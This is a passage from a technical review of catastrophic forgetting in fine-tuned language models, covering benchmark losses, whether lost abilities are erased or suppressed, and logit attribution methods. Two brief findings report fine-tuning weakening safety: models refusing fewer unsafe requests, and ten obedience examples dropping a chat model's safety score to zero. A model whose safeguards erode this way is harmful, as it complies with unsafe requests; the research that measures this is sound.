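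Some of the largest losses were partly failures to give the answer in the expected form, so a wrong answer on a benchmark does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the fact. Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, which lost 21.4 points overall, sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models that Nvidia had trained to reason about code replied with an option's number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues also tested pretrained models with extra training in code. Forgetting looked large with a chat-style prompt, but much of it disappeared when the models were first shown a few worked examples.

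### Abilities that accuracy leaves out

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, treat such failures as losses in their own right. They count as forgetting any systematic change from the base model that makes it less capable, less reliable or worse to use, and they sort abilities into three groups:

- what a model *can* do when someone asks in the best way, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and doing both in other languages;
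- what it does *by default*, such as whether it refuses a request and how long its answers are;
- *how* it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools and remembering what a user said earlier in a conversation.

They fine-tuned seven chat models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half from the new domain, and the DPO data had 126,000 pairs of answers, 40% from the new domain. The rest of both datasets was general instructions, code and conversation. They tested the models on 28 existing benchmarks, some of which they adapted.

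Thede and colleagues report changes as percentages of the base model's score, whereas Harmon and colleagues use percentage points. On the first measure, a fall of 29.4% would lower a score of 60 to about 42.

A developer who runs only a couple of standard benchmarks can miss a large loss in another ability. After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

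Multilingual performance suffered the most of any ability. It fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models after SFT on legal data and by around 9% after DPO, while the Gemma models kept most of their multilingual performance. Contextual comprehension (answering questions from a passage in the prompt) fell by less than 5% in every model family. General knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma after SFT, mainly because of drops in maths and code.

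SFT changed default behaviour more than most skills, as these results for the legal data show.

| Change after SFT | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the key points in a good answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

The models also became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. After DPO on legal data, the refusal score fell by 7.1% in Llama and 1.1% in Qwen. These drops are modest compared with the other changes, but a test of knowledge would not detect them.

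Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether a change in default behaviour counts as harm depends on what the model is for. A lawyer, for example, may prefer shorter answers with fewer emojis. One of the biggest falls, 54.9% for Gemma, came from a test in which they cut the question off the end of a long text and measured how often the model tried to respond anyway. A model that doesn't respond when the question is missing may be behaving sensibly. The falls in multilingual performance are easier to call a loss because those tests have right answers.

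Thede and colleagues also tested whether abilities decline together by calculating the correlation between each pair of abilities across models, domains and training methods. If fine-tuning caused one general decline, the models that lost most on one ability should tend to lose most on the others. The median strength of the correlations was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two-thirds of the pairs were below 0.3. A few abilities did move together, including answer length, the use of formatting and consistency over a conversation. Noisy tests would also weaken the correlations, so the result doesn't prove that each ability declines for its own reason. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning makes a model slightly worse at everything by a similar amount.

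Thede and colleagues cover many more kinds of ability than Harmon and colleagues, but they compare scores before and after training, so gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Harmon and colleagues avoid that problem but test only multiple-choice questions.

### SFT, preference training and attempts to limit the damage

Harmon and colleagues group SFT and RL on reasoning together because they saw similar gains and losses from both training methods, but Thede and colleagues found a large difference between SFT and DPO. In a controlled comparison that matched the number of examples, the mix of domains, the learning rate and the batch size, average forgetting stayed below 3% with DPO but reached 12.7% with SFT.

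In the main experiments, scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by an average of 4.3% across the seven models after DPO and 2.3% after SFT. Less learning therefore doesn't explain why DPO caused less forgetting. A more likely explanation is that DPO scores each answer relative to a frozen copy of the base model, which discourages the new model from moving far from that copy. SFT pushes the model towards the example answers, even if the base model would have been very unlikely to write them.

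Using DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of key points went from 14.1% below the base model to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues caution that higher scores may not mean the abilities have recovered, since a model could raise some scores by padding its answers.

CapTrack includes a smaller experiment with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL, on three mid-sized models. Average forgetting was around 4%, close to the figure for DPO, although Llama got noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format. Harmon and colleagues compared public models from different developers, who used different data as well as different methods, so their results can't isolate the effect of the method. CapTrack's controlled comparison is better evidence that the method matters.

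Changing the data helped less. Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mix with the same amount of general instruction data and saw less forgetting on some abilities and more on others.

Two ways of restraining the weight changes produced the same trade-off. One was model merging, which combines the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model, and the other was LoRA at different ranks. Giving the fine-tuned model more weight in the merge, or raising the LoRA rank, improved legal performance and increased forgetting. Six variants of merging on Llama 3.1 8B all followed this pattern, and so did raising LoRA's learning rate.

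Harmon and colleagues had mixed results with merging too. Merging Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with OpenThinker, a reasoning model made from it, improved overall performance slightly. Merging Qwen with OpenThinker3 produced a model that repeated words and often never reached an answer. They suspect that the two models' weights had become too different to combine.

Learning and forgetting may still be separable despite these failures. Merging and LoRA restrain the update as a whole. Some merging methods also discard most of the weight changes, but they choose which to discard by size or at random, not by the abilities each change affects.

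### Do larger models forget less?

Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models generally forget less, but Thede and colleagues find no consistent effect of size, except that smaller models lose more of their ability to cite the right source. Harmon and colleagues' figures suggest that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The table shows points lost after the correction for guessing. The s1.1 models are Qwen chat models given a little extra training on worked reasoning.

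| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → chat model, all questions | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 → chat model, knowledge only | 6.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder → chat model | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Chat model → s1.1 | – | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

Forgetting declines steadily with size in three of the five rows. But it rises between 3 and 14 billion weights when Qwen2.5 becomes a coding model, and the 3-billion-weight chat model lost the least knowledge. This is partly because small models have less knowledge to lose. As a share of the answers that reflected real knowledge in the base model, the coding models' losses fall from 13% at 3 billion weights to 9% at 32 billion.

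CapTrack's design makes a trend with model size hard to detect. Its large group contains one Llama and one Qwen, its small group contains one Qwen and one Gemma, and only the middle group has all three families. Because the families differ so much in what they forget, any effect of size is mixed with the effect of family. The largest Qwen model is also hard to classify by size, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion weights for each token.

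CapTrack's use of relative changes probably isn't the explanation. A loss of five points is 10% of a score of 50 but less than 6% of a score of 90, so relative changes make losses look smaller for models that start with high scores. Those are usually the larger models, so a benefit of size should have been easier to see.

On this evidence, larger models seem to forget somewhat less than smaller ones in the same family when the training is similar. This doesn't hold for every ability, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will keep a particular skill.

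The studies' maths results also conflict. Maths improved in most of the models that Harmon and colleagues tested but got worse in several of Thede and colleagues' models. Many of Harmon and colleagues' comparisons are between a pretrained model and a later chat or reasoning model whose training included maths. Thede and colleagues instead took finished chat models and trained them on law or medicine, so their models had less room to improve at maths and more ability to lose.

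### Are the same examples forgotten each time?

Besides sorting questions by subject, researchers can look for a pattern in forgetting by fine-tuning the same model on many different tasks and checking whether performance drops on the same examples each time.

Individual cases of forgetting can look arbitrary. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected single mistakes in the language model FLAN-T5 and checked which of its earlier answers changed. After they corrected its answer to an exam question about public relations, the model got a question wrong that asked whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were duplicates.

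On the question about losing weight, the correct answer began with "Duplicates", which had a logit of −2.23, barely ahead of "Not" at −2.30. The correction lowered "Duplicates" by 0.40 and "Not" by only 0.26, which put "Not" ahead. On the exam question, the logits of the same two words fell by more than 3, but the answer didn't change because neither word was close to being chosen. Part of that change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words were almost tied.

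The number of answers that change is also a limited measure of how much a model has changed. A tiny shift can flip an answer that was nearly tied, while the model's confidence in another answer can drop sharply without changing the answer.

Jin and Ren tried to predict forgetting from this carry-over of logits. Their method worked reasonably well on BART models but failed on T5, the model type in the example. Their later work on OLMo, which used severity and vulnerability scores, ignored the content of the examples and predicted forgetting from records of what earlier fine-tuning had damaged.

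The pattern in that record is low-rank, so a few pairs of lists, one scoring the tasks and the other the documents, can reproduce most of a very large table of results. With a single pair, the most forgotten documents are the same whatever the new task. Each further pair allows some documents to be forgotten more after certain tasks. In OLMo-7B, for instance, the second pair picked out posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, which the model forgot less after learning to summarise and more after some paraphrasing tasks.

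The pattern is also repeatable. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B again with a different random seed, the amount of forgetting on each document had a correlation of 0.94 between the two runs.

Most of the predictable forgetting doesn't depend on the new task. Jin and Ren tested methods for predicting which answers an OLMo chat model would start getting wrong. They compared their best method with a much simpler one, which adds a score for the task to a score for the example and so ranks the examples in the same order for every task. On new tasks similar to those it had seen, the simple method scored 55.8 out of 100, against 58.2 for the best method. On less similar tasks, the simple method scored slightly higher, 43.6 against 42.9.

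This complicates Nanda's question of whether fine-tuning harms specific capabilities or makes a model generally worse. Forgetting can be specific, because it mostly affects certain examples, and still be general, because performance on those examples drops whatever the model learns next. But we can't tell from a low-rank pattern how many examples account for most of the loss. We would also need to know how unequal the vulnerability scores are.

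The fragile examples also don't correspond neatly to subjects or skills. Jin and Ren took the four strongest patterns in each of two OLMo models and checked whether the documents most involved came disproportionately from one source, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or scientific papers. They found a distinctive source, Stack Overflow, for only one of the eight patterns. The sources are broad, so the documents may share some narrower feature that this check would miss.

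Jin and Ren also investigated why the damage depends more on the new task in newer models. In a small experiment with networks that recognise rotated handwritten digits, a single pattern explained over 80% of the variation in damage when the new rotations lay outside the range of the original ones, but only about half when they overlapped. They suggest that newer language models resemble the overlapping case because their earlier training already covers much of the fine-tuning data.

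Jin and Ren mixed small amounts of the original data back into fine-tuning, favouring examples they predicted the model would forget. In most of their tests, this limited the rise in loss on other original examples more than random selection did. But it barely helped the chat model that had lost nearly half its IFEval score. That model scored 39.9 before fine-tuning, 21.0 after fine-tuning without the targeted examples, and 21.1 with them.

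## Is a lost ability erased, or only no longer used?

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a chat model, and afterwards the model answers French questions in English. Fine-tuning could have caused this in two ways, which would produce the same test scores. It may have erased the model's French, by changing the weights that held the vocabulary and grammar until they no longer work. Or it may only have suppressed the French, leaving those weights usable while a change elsewhere steers every answer towards English.

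Researchers need to know whether an ability was erased or only suppressed before they search for the damage, because they will find different things in each case. If a model's French is only suppressed, restoring a single attention head might bring the whole language back. That head would only have affected the choice of language, but researchers could easily mistake it for where the model stored its French. So a loss can be concentrated in one component even when the lost ability depends on most of the network. If the French is erased, the relevant parts are the ones that held it, and there may be thousands.

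In this report, an ability survives if the fine-tuned model still holds what it learned about that ability before fine-tuning, even if prompting can't recover it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead counts an ability as erased if no prompt can bring it back, even if a little retraining can. The four common tests of survival are changing the prompt, reading the model's activations, retraining the model briefly and attaching a repair module. Each can accidentally teach the model the ability it is supposed to detect, so each needs a control.

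### Different prompts

The simplest test is to prompt the fine-tuned model in a different way. Because this leaves the weights unchanged, a correct answer shows that the model can still produce it.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Under this hypothesis, the model applies the wrong skill even though the right one is intact. When they translated prompts into other languages, making them less like the mostly English fine-tuning data, some of the lost abilities came back.

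A new prompt can also help for other reasons. It may be a better prompt for any model, which the tester can check by giving it to the base model too. Its worked examples may also teach the task on the spot, which the tester can check by giving the same prompt to a similar model that never had the ability.

Failure to recover an ability by prompting is weak evidence that it was erased, because fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to prompts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of new tasks and tested them on four general benchmarks, with and without five worked examples in the prompt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the examples raised the average score from 42.2 to 46.6 before fine-tuning, but lowered it from 37.7 to 27.0 after fine-tuning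 on a sequence of classification tasks.

Jiang and colleagues still conclude that forgetting comes mostly from activating the wrong internal function rather than overwriting the old ones. They represent each task by a "function vector", the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads that do most to carry the task from the worked examples to the answer. Some scores also recovered on their own. Llama 2's score for counting objects dropped to 67% of its original value after the second task in one sequence, then reached 122% two tasks later. That would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased the ability, although the later tasks may have taught the model something useful for counting.

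### Probes, and the "wrapper" experiments

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If a probe can tell from the residual stream whether a French noun is masculine or feminine, the model still represents that information, even if its output gets the gender wrong. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) compared probes with the output layers of networks trained on a series of tasks. In pretrained networks, the information available to the probes barely declined, even where the outputs got worse.

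A flexible enough probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe's 90% accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence that the activations encode the information if the probe also reaches 85% on random labels. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network, so random-label accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. A stronger control is to probe a similar model that never learned the ability. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model can still use it.

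Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used probes and other tests to support the idea of a wrapper, a small change on top of an intact ability. They trained small transformers on tasks such as counting how often *a* occurs in a string of letters, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting the *a*s and then adding one, and that added step would be the wrapper.

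Accuracy on counting *a* fell fastest when this shortcut was available and *b* had been rare in pretraining. But after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and made the model worse at counting *b*. Jain and colleagues used the old task to choose the neurons, selecting them by how much their removal helped with *a*. Still, deleting so few neurons is unlikely to teach a model to count, so this is better evidence that the ability survived than a probe alone would be.

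Probes could read the number of *a*s from most of the fine-tuned models about as well as from the base model, which suggests that those models kept the old ability. The exception was a model fine-tuned at the higher learning rate when *b* had been rare. The probes were less accurate on that model, so some of its old ability may have been damaged and not just left unused.

### Brief retraining

If an ability survives fine-tuning, a little training on the old task should revive it quickly. Recovery counts as quick only if a model that never had the ability learns it more slowly from the same training.

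Jain and colleagues made this comparison by retraining their models to count *a*. Models whose pretraining often included *b* recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those whose pretraining rarely included it took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count *b* instead, needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. In the hardest case, then, recovery took only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model needed, although the paper's summary describes revival after "only a few gradient steps".

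They repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. Fine-tuning discouraged stories with a twist, and retraining then encouraged them again. Some fine-tuned models still put a twist in up to 69% of their stories, so retraining had little to restore. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the recipe that suppressed them most, alongside a model whose pretraining data had no twists.

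| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, but the comparison model had caught up by step 3,000. Testing only at that point would have revealed no sign that anything had survived.

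Retraining can also teach a model the answers to the test questions. To avoid this, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models on paragraphs about a topic that leave those answers out. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that knowledge researchers had deliberately tried to remove could reappear even when the retraining data didn't contain it.

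In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, such as their birthday and employer, then taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps, and later rose only to about 20%.

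Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly when retraining began after those first 150 steps, and 96% when it began at the very end. Because the facts are random, even this much retraining could not have taught the model the answers in the other half, so it must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their view, the model lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knows to the task.

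Another of their experiments is less convincing. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that encouraged complete obedience, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing is one simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never learned it.

The two groups also place the suppression in different parts of the network. Jain and colleagues often found wrappers in the later half, while Zheng and colleagues attribute the suppression to the earliest layers. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% on a stricter measure.

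### Facts that return without retraining

A model sometimes recovers old facts while training only on new ones, so the tester can't have retaught the old facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* with two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as home towns, between the groups. After the model had learned the facts about both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

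They explain this by splitting the change in the logits for each old fact *a* into two parts:

*z*ₐ(*t*) − *z*ₐ(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v*ₐ(*t*).

Here *c* is the average change over all of A's facts of one kind, such as home towns, and *v*ₐ is the part of the change specific to a single fact. Early in fine-tuning, the model learns that the answer is usually in B's half, which pushes every prediction toward that half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted *c*, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shift applies to one kind of question at a time, so a single correction applied to every context, like the one Yang tested, could easily miss it.

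A real language model sometimes behaved similarly. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had already learned. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen details, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful for the new task. Even in that case, removing one direction from each matrix's weight update restored most of the old facts, so they had not been erased.

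### Fast suppression, slow decay

An ability can be suppressed at first and erased later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both stages in an artificial grammar whose rules they fully knew.

In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, the grammar builds each 16-token sequence as a tree with four levels of rules. A symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those expands into another pair, down to the tokens. There are 24 symbols at each level, and each can expand into any of six pairs, which are synonyms. They trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights for a million steps on sequences from this grammar. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three, which is a little like training on texts that always use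 "begin" and never "commence".

At the start, half of the expansions in the model's output used a deleted rule. This share soon fell to nearly zero at every level, beginning with the rules closest to the tokens. The time this took at level *ℓ* was proportional to *k*^(*ℓ*/2), where *k* is the number of expansions left per symbol. With three left, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues argue that deleting a higher rule changes the next-token probabilities less and so gives a weaker training signal. They acknowledge that their derivation is justified only at the lowest level.

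The ability to *understand* the deleted forms lasted far longer. Luo and colleagues replaced a phrase in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal vectors before and after. The swap barely changed the vectors until training had continued for orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model also predicted the next token almost as well as possible from contexts full of deleted forms. Linear probes gave the same result, and they were trained only on the remaining forms, so they couldn't have learned the deleted ones themselves.

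The eventual decay seems to come from noise. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate *η* at every step. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves about *ηt* in *t* steps. If the gradient's sign fluctuates at random, the steps partly cancel and the weight moves only about *η*√*t*. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for a consistent gradient and 1/*η*² for noise. Across three learning rates, the time to suppression scaled as 1/*η* and the time to decay as 1/*η*². Tripling the learning rate made suppression come three times sooner and decay nine times sooner.

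Luo and colleagues also tested whether the decay was just the result of continued suppression. They changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, but the internal vectors still decayed at the same rate. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay without changing the initial suppression.

The other tests of whether an ability survives gave less clear results on the same model. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence containing deleted forms, it completed the second half almost entirely with the remaining forms. From this prompt alone, a tester would have concluded that the deleted rules were erased, even though the model still understood them.

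Retraining worked better, at least for the three higher levels. Between suppression and decay, the model relearned to write those rules faster than an untrained network learned them. At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than starting from scratch, because the model first had to undo the suppression. This experiment was run only once, but it shows that slow relearning isn't proof of erasure.

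### From an artificial grammar to large models

The grammar lets researchers measure precisely how much of an old ability survives, but it leaves out much of ordinary fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues only removed rules, so the model learned nothing new that might overwrite the old ones. They also fine-tuned for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining in the main experiment. Developers normally fine-tune for a small fraction of the pretraining time, so one might expect fine-tuning of real models to end while their old abilities are only suppressed.

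Their experiment with real text is less reassuring. They trained a model with 34 million weights on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, and its internal representation of French began to deteriorate soon after. At step 100 it could still relearn French almost at once, but by step 1,000 it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had only seen English. The results for English and Turkish were similar.

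A hundred steps was about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of that model's pretraining. That many tokens is well within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. The chemistry data in the earlier OLMo 2 experiment, for example, came to 52 million. The comparison is rough, because the bilingual model was tiny and a whole language was removed from its training data. It also depends on the learning rates. If the 1/*η*² rule applies to larger models, a learning rate ten times lower would delay decay a hundredfold but suppression only tenfold.

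There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files rewritten to use only one style of indentation or one way of formatting strings. They saw a similar gap between suppression and decay only "in limited cases". The grammar results are good evidence that a model can stop using an ability long before losing it, and they suggest why, but a developer can't use them to predict how long the ability will last after a particular model stops using it.

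### Repairing a frozen model

A repair module is a small network that researchers attach to a fine-tuned model without changing the model's own weights. If a small module restores a large ability, the fine-tuned model probably still had most of what that ability needs.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 narrow tasks, such as sorting contract clauses. Their repair module has about 10 million weights, or 0.13% of the model. It reads the model's internal vectors at six layers and adds a correction *r* to the final one, just before the model computes its logits:

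*h*(repaired) = *h*(fine-tuned) + *λ*(*x*) *r*.

The factor *λ* depends on the prompt *x*. Training pushes it towards 1 for general questions and towards 0 for the specialised task, where the correction might do harm. To avoid training a separate module for every model, Tang and colleagues trained a second network to generate each module from the differences between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on 150 prompts.

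In tests on three tasks that the second network had not seen in training, the repaired models kept 99.5% of their specialised performance and reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. But the fine-tuned models had scored about 82% of that average before the repair.

| Average general score | Base | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
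| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repair therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap for Qwen and half of it for Llama.

Some of that improvement was probably new learning. Tang and colleagues trained the modules on labelled examples from the benchmarks' training sets, or on similar material, and several repaired scores exceeded the base model's. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen scored 51.4 before fine-tuning on contract clauses, 53.8 afterwards and 65.4 with the repair. Fine-tuning another Qwen model on reading comprehension lowered its average score only from 63.3 to 63.1, and the repair raised it to 66.7. The control for this test is to train the same kind of module on the undamaged base model. Any gain there is new learning, so only a larger gain in the fine-tuned model suggests that the module has recovered something.

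New learning is less likely to explain the largest recoveries. After Qwen was fine-tuned to classify requests made to a voice assistant, its score on a set of maths problems fell from 39.3 to zero, and the repair brought it back to 35.8. A module this small is unlikely to have learned that much maths from about 7,500 examples. More likely, the model could still do the maths, but fine-tuning had led it to answer with a short label. Llama's maths score recovered only from zero to 9.4, compared with 19.9 for its base model. The rest of its maths ability may have been erased, or the module may have been too weak to restore it.

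Much of the repair also seems to be the same for every model. When Tang and colleagues used a single shared module for all three Qwen models, the average score was only 2.2 points lower, and about two-thirds of the gain remained. The shared module may be reversing a change that fine-tuning caused in all the models, or it may be adding the same new behavior to each. Either way, correcting the final vector doesn't show which components made it wrong.

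## What can direct logit attribution locate?

A logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so direct logit attribution can show which contributions changed when fine-tuning made a prediction worse. It needs only one run each of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, without intervening in either. But the component whose contribution fell most may not be the one that fine-tuning damaged.

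### Splitting a prediction into contributions

The earlier formula for a logit, *u*ₜ · *x*, left out a rescaling step. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides *x* by the root mean square of its entries, *σ*, and multiplies each entry by a learned number. If *G* stands for those learned numbers, the logit of token *t* is

*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ · *Gx* / *σ*.

Every component affects *σ*, so the logit isn't strictly a sum of separate contributions. The usual solution is to fix *σ* at its value from the actual run. A component that added the vector *c* then contributed *u*ₜ · *Gc* / *σ*, and these contributions add up to the logit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this number is the component's direct effect, the amount the logit would fall if we deleted the component's output from the final sum and changed nothing else.

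A single logit is hard to interpret because logits have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If fine-tuning led an MLP layer to add 2 to every logit, the predictions would stay the same, but the layer would seem to support the correct token much more than before.

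The difference between two logits avoids this problem. The margin of the right token over a rival is

*m* = *z*(right) − *z*(rival) = *u* · *x*, where *u* = *G*(*u*(right) − *u*(rival)) / *σ*.

Here *u* is the scaled output direction, and each component contributes *u* · *c* to the margin. A component that raises the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally contributes nothing to the margin between them, even if it raises both relative to "Melbourne". The result depends on the rival answer, so the rival has to be the same for both models.

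Zhou (2026) had this problem in *Same Targets, Different Computation* when comparing two fine-tuned versions of a model that responded to different prompts. Zhou first used the base model's top-ranked wrong token under each prompt as the rival, but the two rivals matched in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou then rescored the comparison with a shared rival.

### Comparing the base and fine-tuned models

The change in the margin between the two models has two parts:

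*m*(ft) − *m*(base) = (*x*(ft) − *x*(base)) · *u*(base) + *x*(ft) · (*u*(ft) − *u*(base)).

The component part, (*x*(ft) − *x*(base)) · *u*(base), comes from changes in what the components add to the residual stream. Each component's share is the dot product of the change in its output with *u*(base). The output part, *x*(ft) · (*u*(ft) − *u*(base)), comes from changes in the normalisation and the output vectors, so it can't be attributed to any head or MLP layer.

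The output part can be large. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiment, much of the forgetting came from changes to the output vectors of rare tokens, which a search among the heads would probably miss. Even when fine-tuning doesn't change the output weights, *σ* can change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate that a 2% change in this scale shifts a gap of 10 logits by 0.2.

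We could also have used *u*(ft) to measure the component part, which would give each component a slightly different share. Both versions are worth calculating because a ranking that depends on this choice is unreliable. Zhou measured a related quantity in five pairs of base and chat models, using each model's output weights in turn, and got nearly the same average both times (1.68 and 1.70 logits).

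### A worked example

Suppose fine-tuning reduces the margin for the right token from 4.0 to 2.5 in two different models, and the output part is zero in both. In model A, one head's contribution falls from 1.8 to 0.5, and the other components together lose 0.2. In model B, 30 components lose 0.05 each.

| | Fall from the top component | Fall from the others | Top component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
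| Model A | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 / 1.5 = 87% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.05 / 1.5 = 3.3% |

The loss in model A is concentrated in one direct contribution, while the loss in model B is spread over many. Both models would get the same score on any test of their predictions for this token.

The cost of a fall in the margin depends on where the margin started. If the right token and its rival are the only serious options, the loss on the token is

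ℓ = log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)).

When the margin falls from 4.0 to 2.5, the probability of the right token drops from 98.2% to 92.4% and the loss rises by 0.06 nats. A fall of the same size from 0.5 to −1.0 raises the loss by 0.84 nats, about 14 times as much. Ranking components by their effect on the margin can therefore give too much weight to tokens the model still predicts well.

We can instead attribute the change in loss directly, which also removes the need to choose a rival. Imagine moving all the logits in a straight line from their base values to their fine-tuned values, and let *p̄*ᵥ be the average probability of token *v* along the way. The change in loss is then exactly

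*d* = Σᵥ *p̄*ᵥ Δ*z*ᵥ − Δ*z*(right),

where Δ*z* is the change in a logit. Each Δ*z* is a sum over components plus an output part, so *d* is too. Integrated gradients, a method that Ferrando and colleagues describe for tracing predictions back to the input, relies on similar averaging. In model A, the head accounts for 0.053 of the 0.061 nats, or 87% again. The share is the same because there is only one rival. With several rivals, a component may help the right token against one and hurt it against another, so the two shares can differ.

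### Averaging over many tokens

One token is too small a sample to measure forgetting, so the next step is to repeat the calculation over a large sample of original text. Averaging the results can hide a component that has changed a lot. If a head adds 0.2 nats to the loss on digits and removes 0.2 on quotation marks, and the two are equally common in the sample, its average effect is zero. Adding up each component's harmful and helpful changes separately avoids this cancellation, as does grouping the tokens by type.

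Whether a change looks concentrated can depend on whether we let increases and decreases cancel when we add them up. When Rushing and Nanda disabled an attention head and measured how the neurons in the last MLP layer responded, a few neurons often seemed to account for most of the layer's net response, while many others changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. In one case, in the small model Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of the layer's 4,096 neurons made up only about half of the total absolute change.

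Totals that ignore the sign can instead make a component look important when its effect only varies at random from token to token. A simple precaution is to choose the top components on one half of the text and measure their net effect on the other half.

Another option is to count how often each component is among the ten most changed, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the result. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses this kind of count to find what a model learned in fine-tuning, but it ranks vocabulary tokens by logit change instead of ranking components.

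Adding up the changes across tokens before calculating shares is also safer. On a token where the total change is close to zero, one component's share can be several thousand percent, and a handful of such tokens can ruin an average of shares. Rushing and Nanda had this problem with a similar ratio, so they limited it to between 0 and 100% and looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

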